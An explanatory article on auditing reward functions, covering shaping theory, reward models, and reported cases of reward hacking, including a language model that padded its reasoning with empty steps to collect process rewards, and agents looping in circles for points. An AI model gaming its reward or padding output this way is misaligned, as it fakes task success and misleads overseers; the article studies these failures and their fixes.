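# Auditing reward functions: telling a mistaken term from one that helps learning

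## What a reward function says, and why a strange term is hard to judge

A reward function is the rule that gives a learning system a number for each step it takes or each output it finishes. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the system tries things out and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total of these numbers. Engineers use this method to train game-playing programs, robots, driving software and language models. The numbers are the system's only guide to what its designers want, so a mistake in the rule tends to cause a mistake in behaviour. Auditing a reward function means looking for mistakes in the rule.

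Strange terms are hard to judge because designers often deliberately add terms that do not describe the result they want. For example, a driving program may receive a small reward for keeping to the middle of its lane, although the passenger's goal is to reach a destination. Such a term may be a mistake, or it may make learning faster or even possible, and the two cases can look exactly alike in the written reward function.

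### The Hungry-Thirsty grid

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) illustrates the problem with a simple simulated world. The agent, or learning system, lives on a six-by-six board, which walls with gaps divide into four rooms. Food sits in one corner and water in another. The simulation picks the two corners at random and keeps them fixed for the agent's lifetime of 75,000 steps. At each step the agent can move north, south, east or west, eat, or drink. It can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty, and eating removes hunger for one step. It can drink only at the water. Drinking removes thirst, which then returns with probability 0.1 at each later step. The aim is for the agent to be fed for as many steps as possible, and drinking matters only because it allows the agent to eat.

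A state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. Here it consists of the agent's square, whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty, which makes 36 × 4 = 144 possible states. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. A good policy for this world is to walk to the water and drink when thirsty, and otherwise to walk to the food and eat until thirst returns. How well it works depends on the layout. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues, later reused the grid with layouts that put the food and water between 5 and 16 steps apart. If every move succeeds, an agent that has just drunk reaches the food still able to eat about 59% of the time when it is 5 steps away (0.9⁵) and about 19% of the time when it is 16 steps away (0.9¹⁶).

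Training does not aim at the reward of any single step. It aims at the return, the sum of rewards over a whole episode or lifetime, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Singh and colleagues set it at 0.99, so a reward 16 steps away keeps about 85% of its weight and one 229 steps away keeps about 10%. Small rewards add up, so an agent that receives −0.01 at every step forever has a return of −0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = −1.

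Singh and colleagues let the reward depend only on hunger and thirst, which reduces a reward function to four numbers. They then tried 3,240 such functions, trained agents on each, and counted how many steps the agents spent fed. This one came out best:

| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Fed and thirsty | 1.0 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 0.5 |

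The obvious alternative, a positive reward for being fed and zero for everything else, did very poorly. This suggests that the four numbers in the table help when used together, even if the reason is unclear.

The two negative rewards are easy to accept. Hunger is penalized a little, and hunger with thirst is penalized more, because a thirsty agent cannot eat. The positive rewards are harder to explain. An agent that is fed and thirsty is worse off than one that is fed and not thirsty, since its next attempt to eat will fail, yet it receives twice the reward.

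Singh and colleagues examined the gap between the two negative numbers but left the fed states aside because they occur so rarely. The doubling may be an accident of a coarse search. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) searched without the restriction to a few preset values and found a better function of the same two variables, so the function in the table is the best of 3,240 candidates but not the best possible. The doubling may also be useful, or it may make no difference to the best policy, which can be checked with algebra. A reviewer who saw the 1.0 in code without knowing where it came from would very likely flag it as a bug.

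### Task objective and training reward

The grid is unusual in having its purpose written down separately from its reward. The task objective is what the designers want achieved, here the number of fed steps. The training reward is what the system learns from, here the four numbers in the table. Most projects have only the training reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and judged with confidence that 13 of them rewarded hints about how to drive as well as the outcomes of driving. It studied eight of those 13 closely, and none of the eight stated which parts of the reward were hints and which were outcomes. Knox's later lecture, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, described it as normal in the field to have a single reward function that already mixes the two.

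A shaping term F is a reward added to guide learning. The agent trains on R + F, where R expresses the task objective. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that F leaves the best policies unchanged if it has the form γΦ(next state) − Φ(state), where the potential Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. They also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, a term of any other form may change the best policy.

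*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines misspecification as a training reward's failure to preserve the ranking that the true objective would give, so that worse behaviour scores higher. A difference in the numbers alone is not misspecification. Doubling every reward in the grid, for example, would change all four numbers but not the ranking of policies.

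Reward hacking is the behaviour that can follow, in which the system raises its training reward while failing the task objective. Formal definitions differ on how much has to go wrong. A strict one, which Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022, calls a pair of reward functions hackable if the training reward ranks any policy above one that is truly better. The most successful of the 3,240 functions for the grid is hackable in this sense. Under it, a policy that stands at the water and drinks for all 75,000 steps, never eating, collects about −750. Another policy stays hungry and thirsty for nearly its whole life but manages a single meal, and collects about −3,750. The second policy is better by one fed step under the task objective, yet its training reward is far lower. This supports the complaint in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) that one cannot tell from hackability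 whether training will produce a good or bad policy.

Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues instead define reward hacking by the outcome of training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates their definition, which has two conditions. The training reward must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and the policy that is best by the training reward must do worse on the true reward than the reference policy does. This definition is closer to what an auditor wants to know, but it is much harder to check because it requires estimating where optimisation will end up.

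### Reward models

For many tasks, such as giving a helpful answer, nobody can write the reward as a formula. Developers of language models therefore train a second network, the reward model, to produce the number. People, or another AI system, compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. The standard method uses the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that answer A beats answer B is e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). This equals σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The loss for one pair is −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). It is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by 2, and 2.13 when the rejected answer leads by 2. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't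 change it. OpenAI used this freedom when training InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, to set the average score of human-written answers to zero (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still gives the same pairwise loss as standard, with the score read at the last token of the answer.

### Four verdicts

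A reviewer who finds a strange term in a reward function, or a strange preference in a reward model, can reach one of four conclusions.

1. The term states something wanted. It measures part of the task objective, and without it the system would be indifferent to that part. Knox and colleagues give fuel cost as an example for driving. A fuel term may pull against other aims, but if its weight is right the trade-offs it causes are ones the designers would accept.
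2. The term is shaping that cannot change the best policy. It may speed up learning or slow it down, but a learner that finds the best policy with the term has also found the best policy without it.
3. The term is shaping that helps but can change the best policy. Knox and colleagues regard this as a trap, because designers see faster learning and do not notice that they have lowered the ceiling on final performance. One remedy they suggest is to phase the shaping out as the policy improves.
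4. The term is an error. It has the wrong sign or size, or counts one outcome twice, or rewards something that nobody wants and that does not help learning either.

The right response to a strange term depends on which kind it is. Deleting a term that expresses part of the goal removes that part, and deleting one that helps learning may leave a system that never learns the task. Leaving a mistaken term in place may be worse than either deletion.

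Knox and colleagues found a penalty for changing lanes in one published driving reward. If the penalty is there because passengers dislike being swung from side to side, it reflects something the designers want. If it is there to stop an untrained agent from weaving at random, it is shaping. Knox and colleagues class it as shaping, and point out that it would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably, which looks like an error from the pedestrian's side. The code is the same on every reading, and only the designers' intention differs, which they may never have recorded. Knox and colleagues concede that this classification is partly subjective when the papers do not discuss shaping.

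Knowing the designer's intention would still not be enough to judge a term, because its effect depends on the other terms. Suppose a designer wants the grid agent to learn to drink, and raises the reward for being hungry but not thirsty from −0.01 to 0.5. This looks like a reasonable hint, but it makes never eating the best policy. The agent can now stand at the water and drink for 0.5 at every step, as much as it gets for being fed and not thirsty, with no walking and no risk of thirst. The only state with a higher reward, fed and thirsty, lasts a single step and leaves the agent at −0.05 a step until it gets back to the water. If the designer keeps the 0.5 but raises the reward for being fed to 1,000, the best policy includes eating again. Before their experiments, Booth and colleagues discarded only the plainest cases of this mistake, those in which being hungry but not thirsty gives at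 least as much reward as either of the two fed states. Experts in the same study wrote less obvious versions by hand.

Even a reward with a single term can mislead someone who judges it step by step. In one of Knox's examples, an agent has to reach a goal square quickly. A reward of −1 per step works because the return is then the negative of the travel time. A reward of +1 for each move towards the goal seems more encouraging, but the return is then the number of such moves, which an agent can increase without limit by repeatedly stepping away and coming back.

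A reward's effect also depends on the learner. Booth and colleagues trained two standard algorithms on the same four numbers (−0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, in the order of the table above). Over ten runs, one algorithm averaged 232,055 fed steps during training and the other 107. Thirty further runs narrowed the gap without closing it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simplified version of language model training, that scoring a mediocre answer too low can speed up improvement, because training may otherwise stall around that answer. This happens when the policy starts out more likely to give the mediocre answer than the best one. Comparing the score with the answer's true worth would reveal the error, but whether the error does harm depends on the policy at the start of training, which can't be learned from reading the reward.

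A reward model's criteria are spread over a network's weights rather than written as terms in code. If the model gives long answers higher scores, for example, a reviewer has to discover that tendency before deciding which of the four verdicts it deserves.

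## How a reward that differs from the goal can produce better behaviour

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, described the general problem behind the search that produced the four numbers for the Hungry-Thirsty grid. They start from a designer who can measure success separately from the reward, for example by counting meals. The optimal reward problem is to find the reward function whose trained agent scores highest on the designer's measure:

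r* = the r in 𝓡 that maximises E[M(h)], with h ∼ ⟨A(r), w⟩ and w ∼ P

Here 𝓡 is the set of candidate reward functions, and w is an environment drawn at random from the range P of environments the agent has to work in. A(r) is the learning agent with reward r, and h is the history of everything that happens while it learns and acts in w. M(h) is the designer's score for that history, and E is the average. The formula nests the agent's search for a policy that earns a lot of r inside the designer's search for the r that leads to a lot of M. It does not require r to resemble M.

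The candidates include a reward for exactly what M measures, so the best candidate never scores lower on average than that one. It can score higher only if the agent is limited in some way, because an agent that could immediately find the best policy for any reward would already achieve the highest possible M when rewarded for M. Real agents have short lifetimes, limited senses, inaccurate models of the world or little capacity to plan, and a well-chosen reward can make up for some of these limits.

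Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested the idea by varying how far ahead a simulated bird could plan. The bird lives on a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors and a worm at the end of one of them. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird plans d steps ahead, but the next worm can be eight steps away, so a bird with d less than eight sometimes finds no reward within its planning range and moves at random. Sorg and colleagues added a reward for actions that the bird had not taken recently in its current state.

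With d = 0, the bird moved at random whatever the reward. With d = 8 or more, no reward could beat a reward for worms alone. At depths in between, the added term helped a great deal, at some depths as much as planning two steps further. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this pattern holds in general, and that the benefit of a reward that differs from the goal shrinks as agents become less limited. If so, a term that a weak learner needed may serve no purpose when a stronger learner is trained with the same reward function.

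### The boxes experiment

The clearest example of a strange but useful reward comes from an experiment by Singh and colleagues on another six-by-six board of four rooms. Two boxes sit in two of the four corners, in one of six possible layouts, and stay there for the agent's lifetime. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens a box, it is half-open for one step and then fully open, when the food escapes, so the agent must eat on the step immediately after opening it. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step. A meal satisfies the agent for one step, and the designer measures success by the number of meals.

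The reward could depend on whether the agent was hungry and on the state of the two boxes, but not on the agent's position. This leaves seven situations, each with a reward between −1 and 1. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 of these reward functions under two conditions. In the constant condition, the agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the step condition, it lived for 20,000 steps and there was no food during the first half. The table compares the best reward function overall with the best meal-only one, which gives one reward when the agent is fed and a lower reward when it is hungry.

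| Situation | Constant: best | Constant: best meal-only | Step: best | Step: best meal-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fed, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open and one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one open and one half-open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
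| Hungry, one closed and one half-open | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In both conditions, the agent ate more meals under the best reward than under the best meal-only reward. The two rewards differ mainly in that the best one favours opening boxes, which does not feed the agent but is necessary for every meal. Under a meal-only reward, an agent that opens a box by chance and then walks away learns nothing from it, because it receives a signal only after it happens to open a box and eat in the right order. Under the best reward, it receives a signal as soon as it opens the box.

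This advantage is clearer in the step condition. For the first 10,000 steps the agent cannot eat, so a meal-only reward is the same everywhere. The best reward is still higher when a box is half open, so the agent spends this time learning how to reach and open the boxes, and it can start eating as soon as food appears. The incentive is easy to miss in the table because no situation with a half-open box has a positive reward in the step condition. The reward there is −0.01, compared with −0.05 in other hungry situations.

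Another oddity is that a meal is worth more when both boxes are open. An open box closes after ten steps on average, and the walk between the boxes is usually shorter, so the agent gets more food by running back and forth than by waiting at one box. Agents with the best reward learned to do this, while agents with the meal-only reward mostly stayed near one box until it closed. The difference between 0.7 and 0.3 probably contributes, because an agent that stays at one box will usually eat while the other is closed.

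The small penalties for hunger also make the agent explore. The agents used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the future return for every action in every state and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. All the estimates began within 0.001 of zero. With a penalty of 0.01 per hungry step, an agent that never eats has a return of −1, so an estimate near zero is far too high. Each time the agent tries an action and remains hungry, the estimate for that action falls and untried actions begin to look better by comparison, so the agent works its way through them. If hunger carries no penalty, the estimates stay near zero wherever the agent goes, and little besides occasional random moves takes it anywhere new.

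Comparing best policies would not reveal this role of the penalty. A reward of 0.705 for being fed and 0 for being hungry is higher than the table's 0.7 and −0.005 by the same amount in every situation, so the best policies are identical. Yet the version with the penalty scored higher in the search. The best reward overall also did much better than the best one that gave zero for hunger, which Singh and colleagues cautiously attribute to the missing optimism. The same effect may partly explain why a reward of zero for hunger did so poorly in the Hungry-Thirsty grid.

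Some of the 54,000 functions rewarded opening the boxes too heavily. Their agents kept both boxes open for more of the time than agents with the best reward did, but they didn't stop to eat. A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that the walk between the boxes takes d steps, that each box has closed by the time the agent returns, and that the only rewards are a for opening and b for eating. An agent that eats collects a + b every d + 2 steps. One that skips the meal collects a every d + 1 steps, which is more reward per step whenever b is less than a/(d + 1). If the walk takes five steps, eating must be worth at least a sixth as much as opening. The best rewards in the table are well above this limit, but a designer who set the numbers by hand could easily fall below it.

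### Feedback, exploration and blind spots

A term such as box-opening gives an agent feedback before it has completed the task. Without such feedback, the agent has to find a whole sequence of correct actions by luck. With two possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 2²⁰ sequences, or just over a million. If only one earns a reward, the agent may have to try about half of them. If each correct action earns a reward, the agent faces 20 separate choices between two actions and can settle each in a few attempts. A term can also place some reward near enough for an agent that plans only a few steps ahead to find, as in the experiment with the bird.

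A second version of that experiment shows how much an exploration bonus can matter. Singh and colleagues changed the bird's senses so that it noticed the worm only when standing on the same square. The bonus for an action was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that state. It was zero for an action the bird had just repeated and close to 1 for one it had not taken for a long time. The table gives the average number of worms the birds ate over 10,000 steps.

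| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on the bonus | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worms only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A simulated bird rewarded only for eating worms did much worse than one that moved at random. Its model of the world led it to expect food wherever it had found food before, so it got stuck. The best reward put nearly seven times as much weight on novelty as on eating, even though the task was only to eat. Most designers want exploration bonuses to fade, but this one had to last because the worm kept moving. A lasting bonus also gives an agent a continuing reason to pursue the bonus instead of the task.

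A reward can also steer an agent away from situations it cannot learn to handle. Sorg and colleagues built a board with a dark room of two squares that the agent's location sensor could not tell apart. An agent rewarded only for eating worms kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. Sorg and colleagues then searched for a better reward and found one that heavily penalized places where the agent's model had recently made errors. Agents with this reward took a longer route around the room, and their intake rose from 0.014 to 0.090 worms per step, close to the maximum possible while avoiding the room. Avoiding the room was not part of the goal, and the penalty helped only because this agent could not learn to cross it.

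### How much learning time shaping saves

These experiments show large gains in worlds that researchers designed to show them. They don't establish that shaping helps in general, and neither does the theorem of Ng and colleagues on potential-based shaping. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the theorem as a guarantee of safety. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) adds that the guarantee covers where learning ends up, not how quickly it gets there. A bad potential can slow learning by any amount, for example by drawing the agent away from the useful parts of the environment.

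Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, proved one of the few results about learning speed. They assume that the designer supplies a rough guess at each state's value, meaning the highest return an agent can expect from there, and that the true value is never more than β times the guess. Multiplying the guess by β therefore gives a ceiling on the true value. If the ceiling for one action is below what the agent can get from another, the agent can drop the first action and ignore every state it could reach only that way. In a maze where the agent starts in the middle and the goal is to the right, a good guess rules out the whole left half.

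Gupta and colleagues measure learning by regret, which is how far the agent's total return over T rounds falls short of the best policy's. The main part of their bound on regret is proportional to √(S × A × T), where A is the number of actions and S is the number of states the guess has not ruled out. If a guess halves S and nothing else changes, this part of the bound falls by about 30%, and the agent needs half as many rounds to reach a given average shortfall per round.

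In simulations by Gupta and colleagues, agents with shaping learned faster than agents with only a general exploration bonus. The gain was large in a maze with a long useless corridor and small in a maze with only one way to go, where there was nothing to rule out. Very inaccurate guesses held the agents back in the corridors. These results do not carry over directly to ordinary practice, because the researchers used the guess to scale the exploration bonus and cap the agent's estimates, whereas most designers simply add a term to the reward.

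*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) separates the effects of shaping and exploration in a simple environment whose size depends on two numbers, n₁ and n₂. Without either, the expected cost of learning is at least 2ⁿ¹ − 1. With an exploration bonus alone it is n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2), and with both shaping and a bonus it is at most n₁ + n₂ + 2. If both numbers are 20, the costs are more than a million, 840 and at most 42. With shaping alone, the agent must still reach the goal by luck the first time, but it then has the best policy immediately. In this case, the bonus gets the agent to the goal, and shaping saves it from having to rediscover the route.

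Proofs of this kind depend on the environment the researcher picks. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) defines a measure of difficulty meant to apply to the environments researchers actually use. The measure is based on a simple learner that chooses each action by trying every sequence of k actions, following each one with m episodes of random play, and keeping the sequence with the best average return. With A possible actions and episodes of T steps, this takes T² × A^H steps in total, where H = k + log_A(m). The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives the learner an even chance of finding the best policy.

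When only one sequence earns a reward, random play almost never finds it, so m must be enormous and the effective horizon is about as long as the episode. When every correct action earns a reward, the effective horizon is short and hardly depends on the length of the episode, even if the agent receives the total only at the end. By this measure, partial credit makes learning easier, rather than earlier rewards, because the learner needs a correct action to raise the average return even when it plays badly afterwards.

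Laidlaw and colleagues computed this measure for 155 environments and compared it with the training time of two widely used algorithms, PPO and DQN. It tracked training time better than four earlier measures. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ steps of training, while both algorithms needed fewer than 1.5 million. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extends the measure to environments with an element of chance and reports a similar match. The paper's own simple learning algorithm solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that neither could solve.

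The evidence on shaping itself is weaker. The 2023 study by Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan included 77 versions of small grid worlds with potential-based shaping. The correlation between predicted and measured changes in training time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. Laidlaw and colleagues call these predictions accurate, but an older measure had a correlation of 0.70 for DQN.

Their figures also show that shaping had little effect in most of these worlds. Three of the measures do not depend on the reward and so predict no change in training time. These predictions were off by a median factor of only 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN, which means that in half of the cases shaping sped up or slowed down training by no more than these factors. The savings can be enormous when an agent would otherwise have to find a long sequence of actions by luck, but an auditor should not assume that a shaping term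 has much effect just because someone added it.

### The best policy or the trained agent

The searches that produced these rewards break a rule found in introductory textbooks. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise in their reinforcement learning textbook that a reward should specify what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. In their example, a chess program should be rewarded for winning and not for taking pieces, since it might otherwise learn to take pieces and lose. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give similar advice in their artificial intelligence textbook. Gupta and colleagues accept the rule in principle but observe that practitioners often have to add hints about how to do the task.

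Sutton and Barto, who wrote the rule, also make room for exploration. Their textbook includes an algorithm, Dyna-Q+, that plans as if each action earned a bonus that grows with the time since the agent last tried it. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work by Sutton as a precedent for the bonus they gave the bird. Barto also worked on the boxes experiment, so he has contributed to both approaches.

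Turner (2022) rejects the rule's starting point, arguing in *Reward is not the optimization target* that designers should not read a reward as a statement of how good an outcome is. In the training methods Turner has in mind, a reward makes the agent more likely to repeat the kind of action that led to it, and the size of the reward determines how strong this effect is. Designers should therefore ask which habits of thought a schedule of rewards will build. Turner names reward shaping as the most prominent counterexample to the view that rewards express preferences.

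*Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities* illustrates the point with a dog learning to stand on its hind legs. The trainer gives it a treat when its front paws briefly leave the ground because this helps it learn to stand, not because the trainer values slightly raised paws. Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* concludes more generally that a training signal need not directly reflect what the designer wants.

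Turner also questions judging a reward by the policy that maximises it. Some algorithms provably reach that policy, but the proofs assume that information about every large reward eventually spreads to every state from which the agent could reach it. A person trained this way would eventually travel across the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. Real agents do not try everything, so what they learn depends on which rewards they encounter during training.

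Critics reply that this covers too few systems. Turner later limited the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from rewards without a model of the world. Seth Herd, in *When is reward ever the optimization target*, thinks Turner is right about some systems, but that the ones capable enough to be dangerous will pursue maximum reward unless their designers take great care to prevent it. Another objection in the same source is that a model-free method can produce a network that has learned to plan for reward, so the limitation doesn't save the argument.

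For an audit, whether the agent cares about reward matters less than whether its behaviour comes to exploit the reward function. An agent can learn to exploit it without caring about reward, because when it stumbles on a loophole it receives the reward, and training then makes the same behaviour more likely. Turner accepts this in the case of an agent that presses its own reward button while exploring, and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the effect of pressing it. That advice is harder to follow when the loophole is a term in the reward function that nobody has recognised as a loophole.

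The underlying disagreement is whether to judge a reward by its maximiser, the policy that would earn the most of it, or by the agent that training with it produces. The two tests can give opposite results. Sorg and colleagues trained an agent to control the acrobot, a hanging arm with two segments, by applying force at the middle joint. The goal is to swing the tip above a line as quickly as possible, and the usual reward is −1 per step. The best reward they found was the height of the tip minus 0.1, where height is measured on a scale from −1 to 1 and the line is at 0.5. Agents with this reward finished 50 episodes in fewer steps than agents with the usual one, except at the coarsest resolution tested for representing the arm's position.

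The same reward looks like a mistake when judged by the behaviour that would maximise it. An agent that could keep the tip just below the line would collect nearly 0.4 at every step, whereas crossing the line would end the episode, so no more reward would follow. Any movement that kept the average height above 0.1 without reaching the line would eventually collect more reward than finishing. The acrobot may be unable to move like that, or 50 episodes may be too few to learn it. Either way, the good result depends on something outside the reward function.

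Testing the trained agent gives more direct evidence, but it requires a separate measure of success, and the result holds only for that learner and that amount of training. Checking the policy that earns the most reward is a stricter test, which would reject some useful terms, such as the bird's large bonus for novelty. This test becomes more relevant as training brings an agent closer to that policy. *Reward Function Design*, a collection of essays on which rewards lead to which kinds of agent, describes training as shaping an agent's motivations to fit the reward, and warns that the agent may end up exploiting errors in the reward if the fit is too close. Stopping training early might avoid this, but according to the essays, a simple early stop would probably be too crude, and more selective limits would probably bring their own problems. A designer who trained the acrobot for a million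 episodes instead of 50 might have to discard the reward that worked best at 50.

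## Cases in which shaping terms were exploited

The acrobot agents did not find the possible loophole in their reward in 50 episodes of training, but many other agents have found loopholes in theirs. Researchers have described such cases since the 1990s, first in simulated vehicles and robots and later in language models. Most of them result from a few kinds of mistake in the reward.

### Rewarding progress without charging for retreat

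Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. To give it feedback along the way, they rewarded it in their first experiments for driving towards the goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the rest. The fault was plain from the agent's path, and Randløv and Alstrøm went on to solve the task. Some later accounts wrongly place the circles close to the goal.

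Toryn Klassen's 2016 slides on the work of Ng and colleagues illustrate the problem with four positions in a row and a goal to the right of the last one. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which gives 100, and there is no discounting. Going straight from the leftmost position to the goal gives a total of 97. If a designer adds 3 to each move to the right except the one into the goal, the same route gives 106. But a move to the right followed by a move back now gives 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent can collect unlimited reward by going back and forth, as in Knox's example of the goal square. Subtracting 3 for every move to the left fixes this, and is a case of potential-based shaping. The pair of moves then gives 2 − 4 = −2, the same as before the designer added anything.

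Another way to avoid false progress is to use only penalties. *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) describes how one team did this in a competition to control a simulated skeleton. The competition's own reward penalized standing still so lightly that agents did not move, so the team multiplied that penalty by eight. The team also wanted to encourage a natural walk, but when it tried positive rewards, agents pursued "fake rewards". It therefore penalized straight knees, crossed legs and feet that pointed the wrong way. Since a penalty can only lower the total, an agent's reward without these penalties is always at least as high as its combined reward. This rules out a false success, but a penalty on straight knees could still exclude the best way of walking.

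### Bonuses that an agent can collect repeatedly

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) recounts a case, credited to Ng and colleagues, in which a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate, because every touch earned the reward again. The reward seems sensible, since the robot has to touch the ball before it can do anything useful. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of shaping to terms that lack the potential-based form.

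*Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills* (2016) reports a similar failure. A simulated striker received small rewards for moving to the ball and for dribbling from a distance. It ended up standing on the ball and scored 1.7 goals on average. The remedy here was a different learning algorithm, which aimed for a minimum average reward that the small bonuses could not supply. An agent trained with it kept searching and scored 74 goals.

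The second striker also earned more reward than the first, so standing on the ball was not the best policy under the reward function. The first striker had only learned to collect the rewards that were easiest to find. In Klassen's example, by contrast, going back and forth does earn the most reward. Checking which policy earns the most reward would therefore catch the back-and-forth loop but could miss standing on the ball.

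OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known case, an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people would say that the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle, timing its movements to hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

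The boat was not racing, but this was clear only from watching it, and someone who saw only the score would have called it a superhuman racer. OpenAI suggested imitating human players, asking people to evaluate whole episodes, or learning from many similar games what a racing game usually rewards, but did not report testing any of these on the boat.

Accounts differ on what kind of mistake this was. A DeepMind article (2020) calls the reward for hitting targets a shaping reward that changed the best policy. In OpenAI's account, the reward was the game's score and stood for the whole task, so the targets were not a hint that anyone at OpenAI had added. DeepMind's description fits in that the targets lie along the course and could guide a learner round it. But an auditor who accepted that description might look for a separate reward for finishing the race, and there was none for the agent to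 learn from without the targets.

Curiosity bonuses can trap an agent in a similar way. A common version rewards the agent for reaching situations that its model of the world predicts badly, which draws it towards unfamiliar places. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent could never predict the next picture, so the television remained a source of reward, and the agent learned to get through the maze much more slowly. A partial remedy is to reward only errors in predicting something that has a fixed right answer for each picture. These errors shrink as the agent sees the same pictures again.

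### Process rewards for trivial steps

Language models that solve mathematics problems write out their reasoning in steps, and a reward for the final answer alone doesn't show which steps were good. A process reward is meant to show this. It usually comes from a reward model that scores each step, and training adds up the scores. If useless steps get positive scores, the language model can increase its total reward by writing more of them.

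Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small language model with a process reward added to a reward for correct answers. The model learned to write steps such as "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Solve", which the reward model scored at 0.98, 0.97 and 0.93. Later steps shrank to a single word or an emoji and still scored above zero. The main experiments gave a correct answer a weight of 5 and the process reward a weight of 1, so about five empty steps could earn as much as solving the problem. One sample solution had a return of 146.42.

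The way Gao and colleagues labelled the reward model's training data probably contributed to the exploit. Another language model completed the solution eight times from each step, and the step counted as correct if any of the eight completions reached the right answer. An empty step doesn't change the chance of solving the problem. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, at least one of eight succeeds about 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸), so an empty step will nearly always count as correct. Summing the scores then counts the step as progress, even though its label means only that it did no damage.

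Gao and colleagues noticed that the solutions were getting longer and had more steps while accuracy fell, and then found the cause by reading samples. They tried two repairs. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold from every score and sets any positive result to zero, so an extra step can at best add nothing. The second, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from each step's score and drops the last score. For a solution with four steps, the process rewards add up to

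(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + r₃ = r₁

The total equals the first step's score, however many steps follow. The table gives the trained models' accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Training reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 24.90 |
| Correct answers only | 30.58 |
| Correct answers and process reward, after one pass through the data | 11.16 |
| With Clip | 30.30 |
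| With Delta | 30.68 |
| With Clip and Delta | 31.44 |

The repairs recovered nearly 20 points of lost performance, but the repaired process reward added less than one point to what rewarding correct answers achieved alone. The repaired reward also improved most measures with five other models. More obvious repairs did worse. When Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions with useless steps, the padded version could still earn the higher return under a fixed penalty per step, which happens whenever the penalty is smaller than the score of a useless step.

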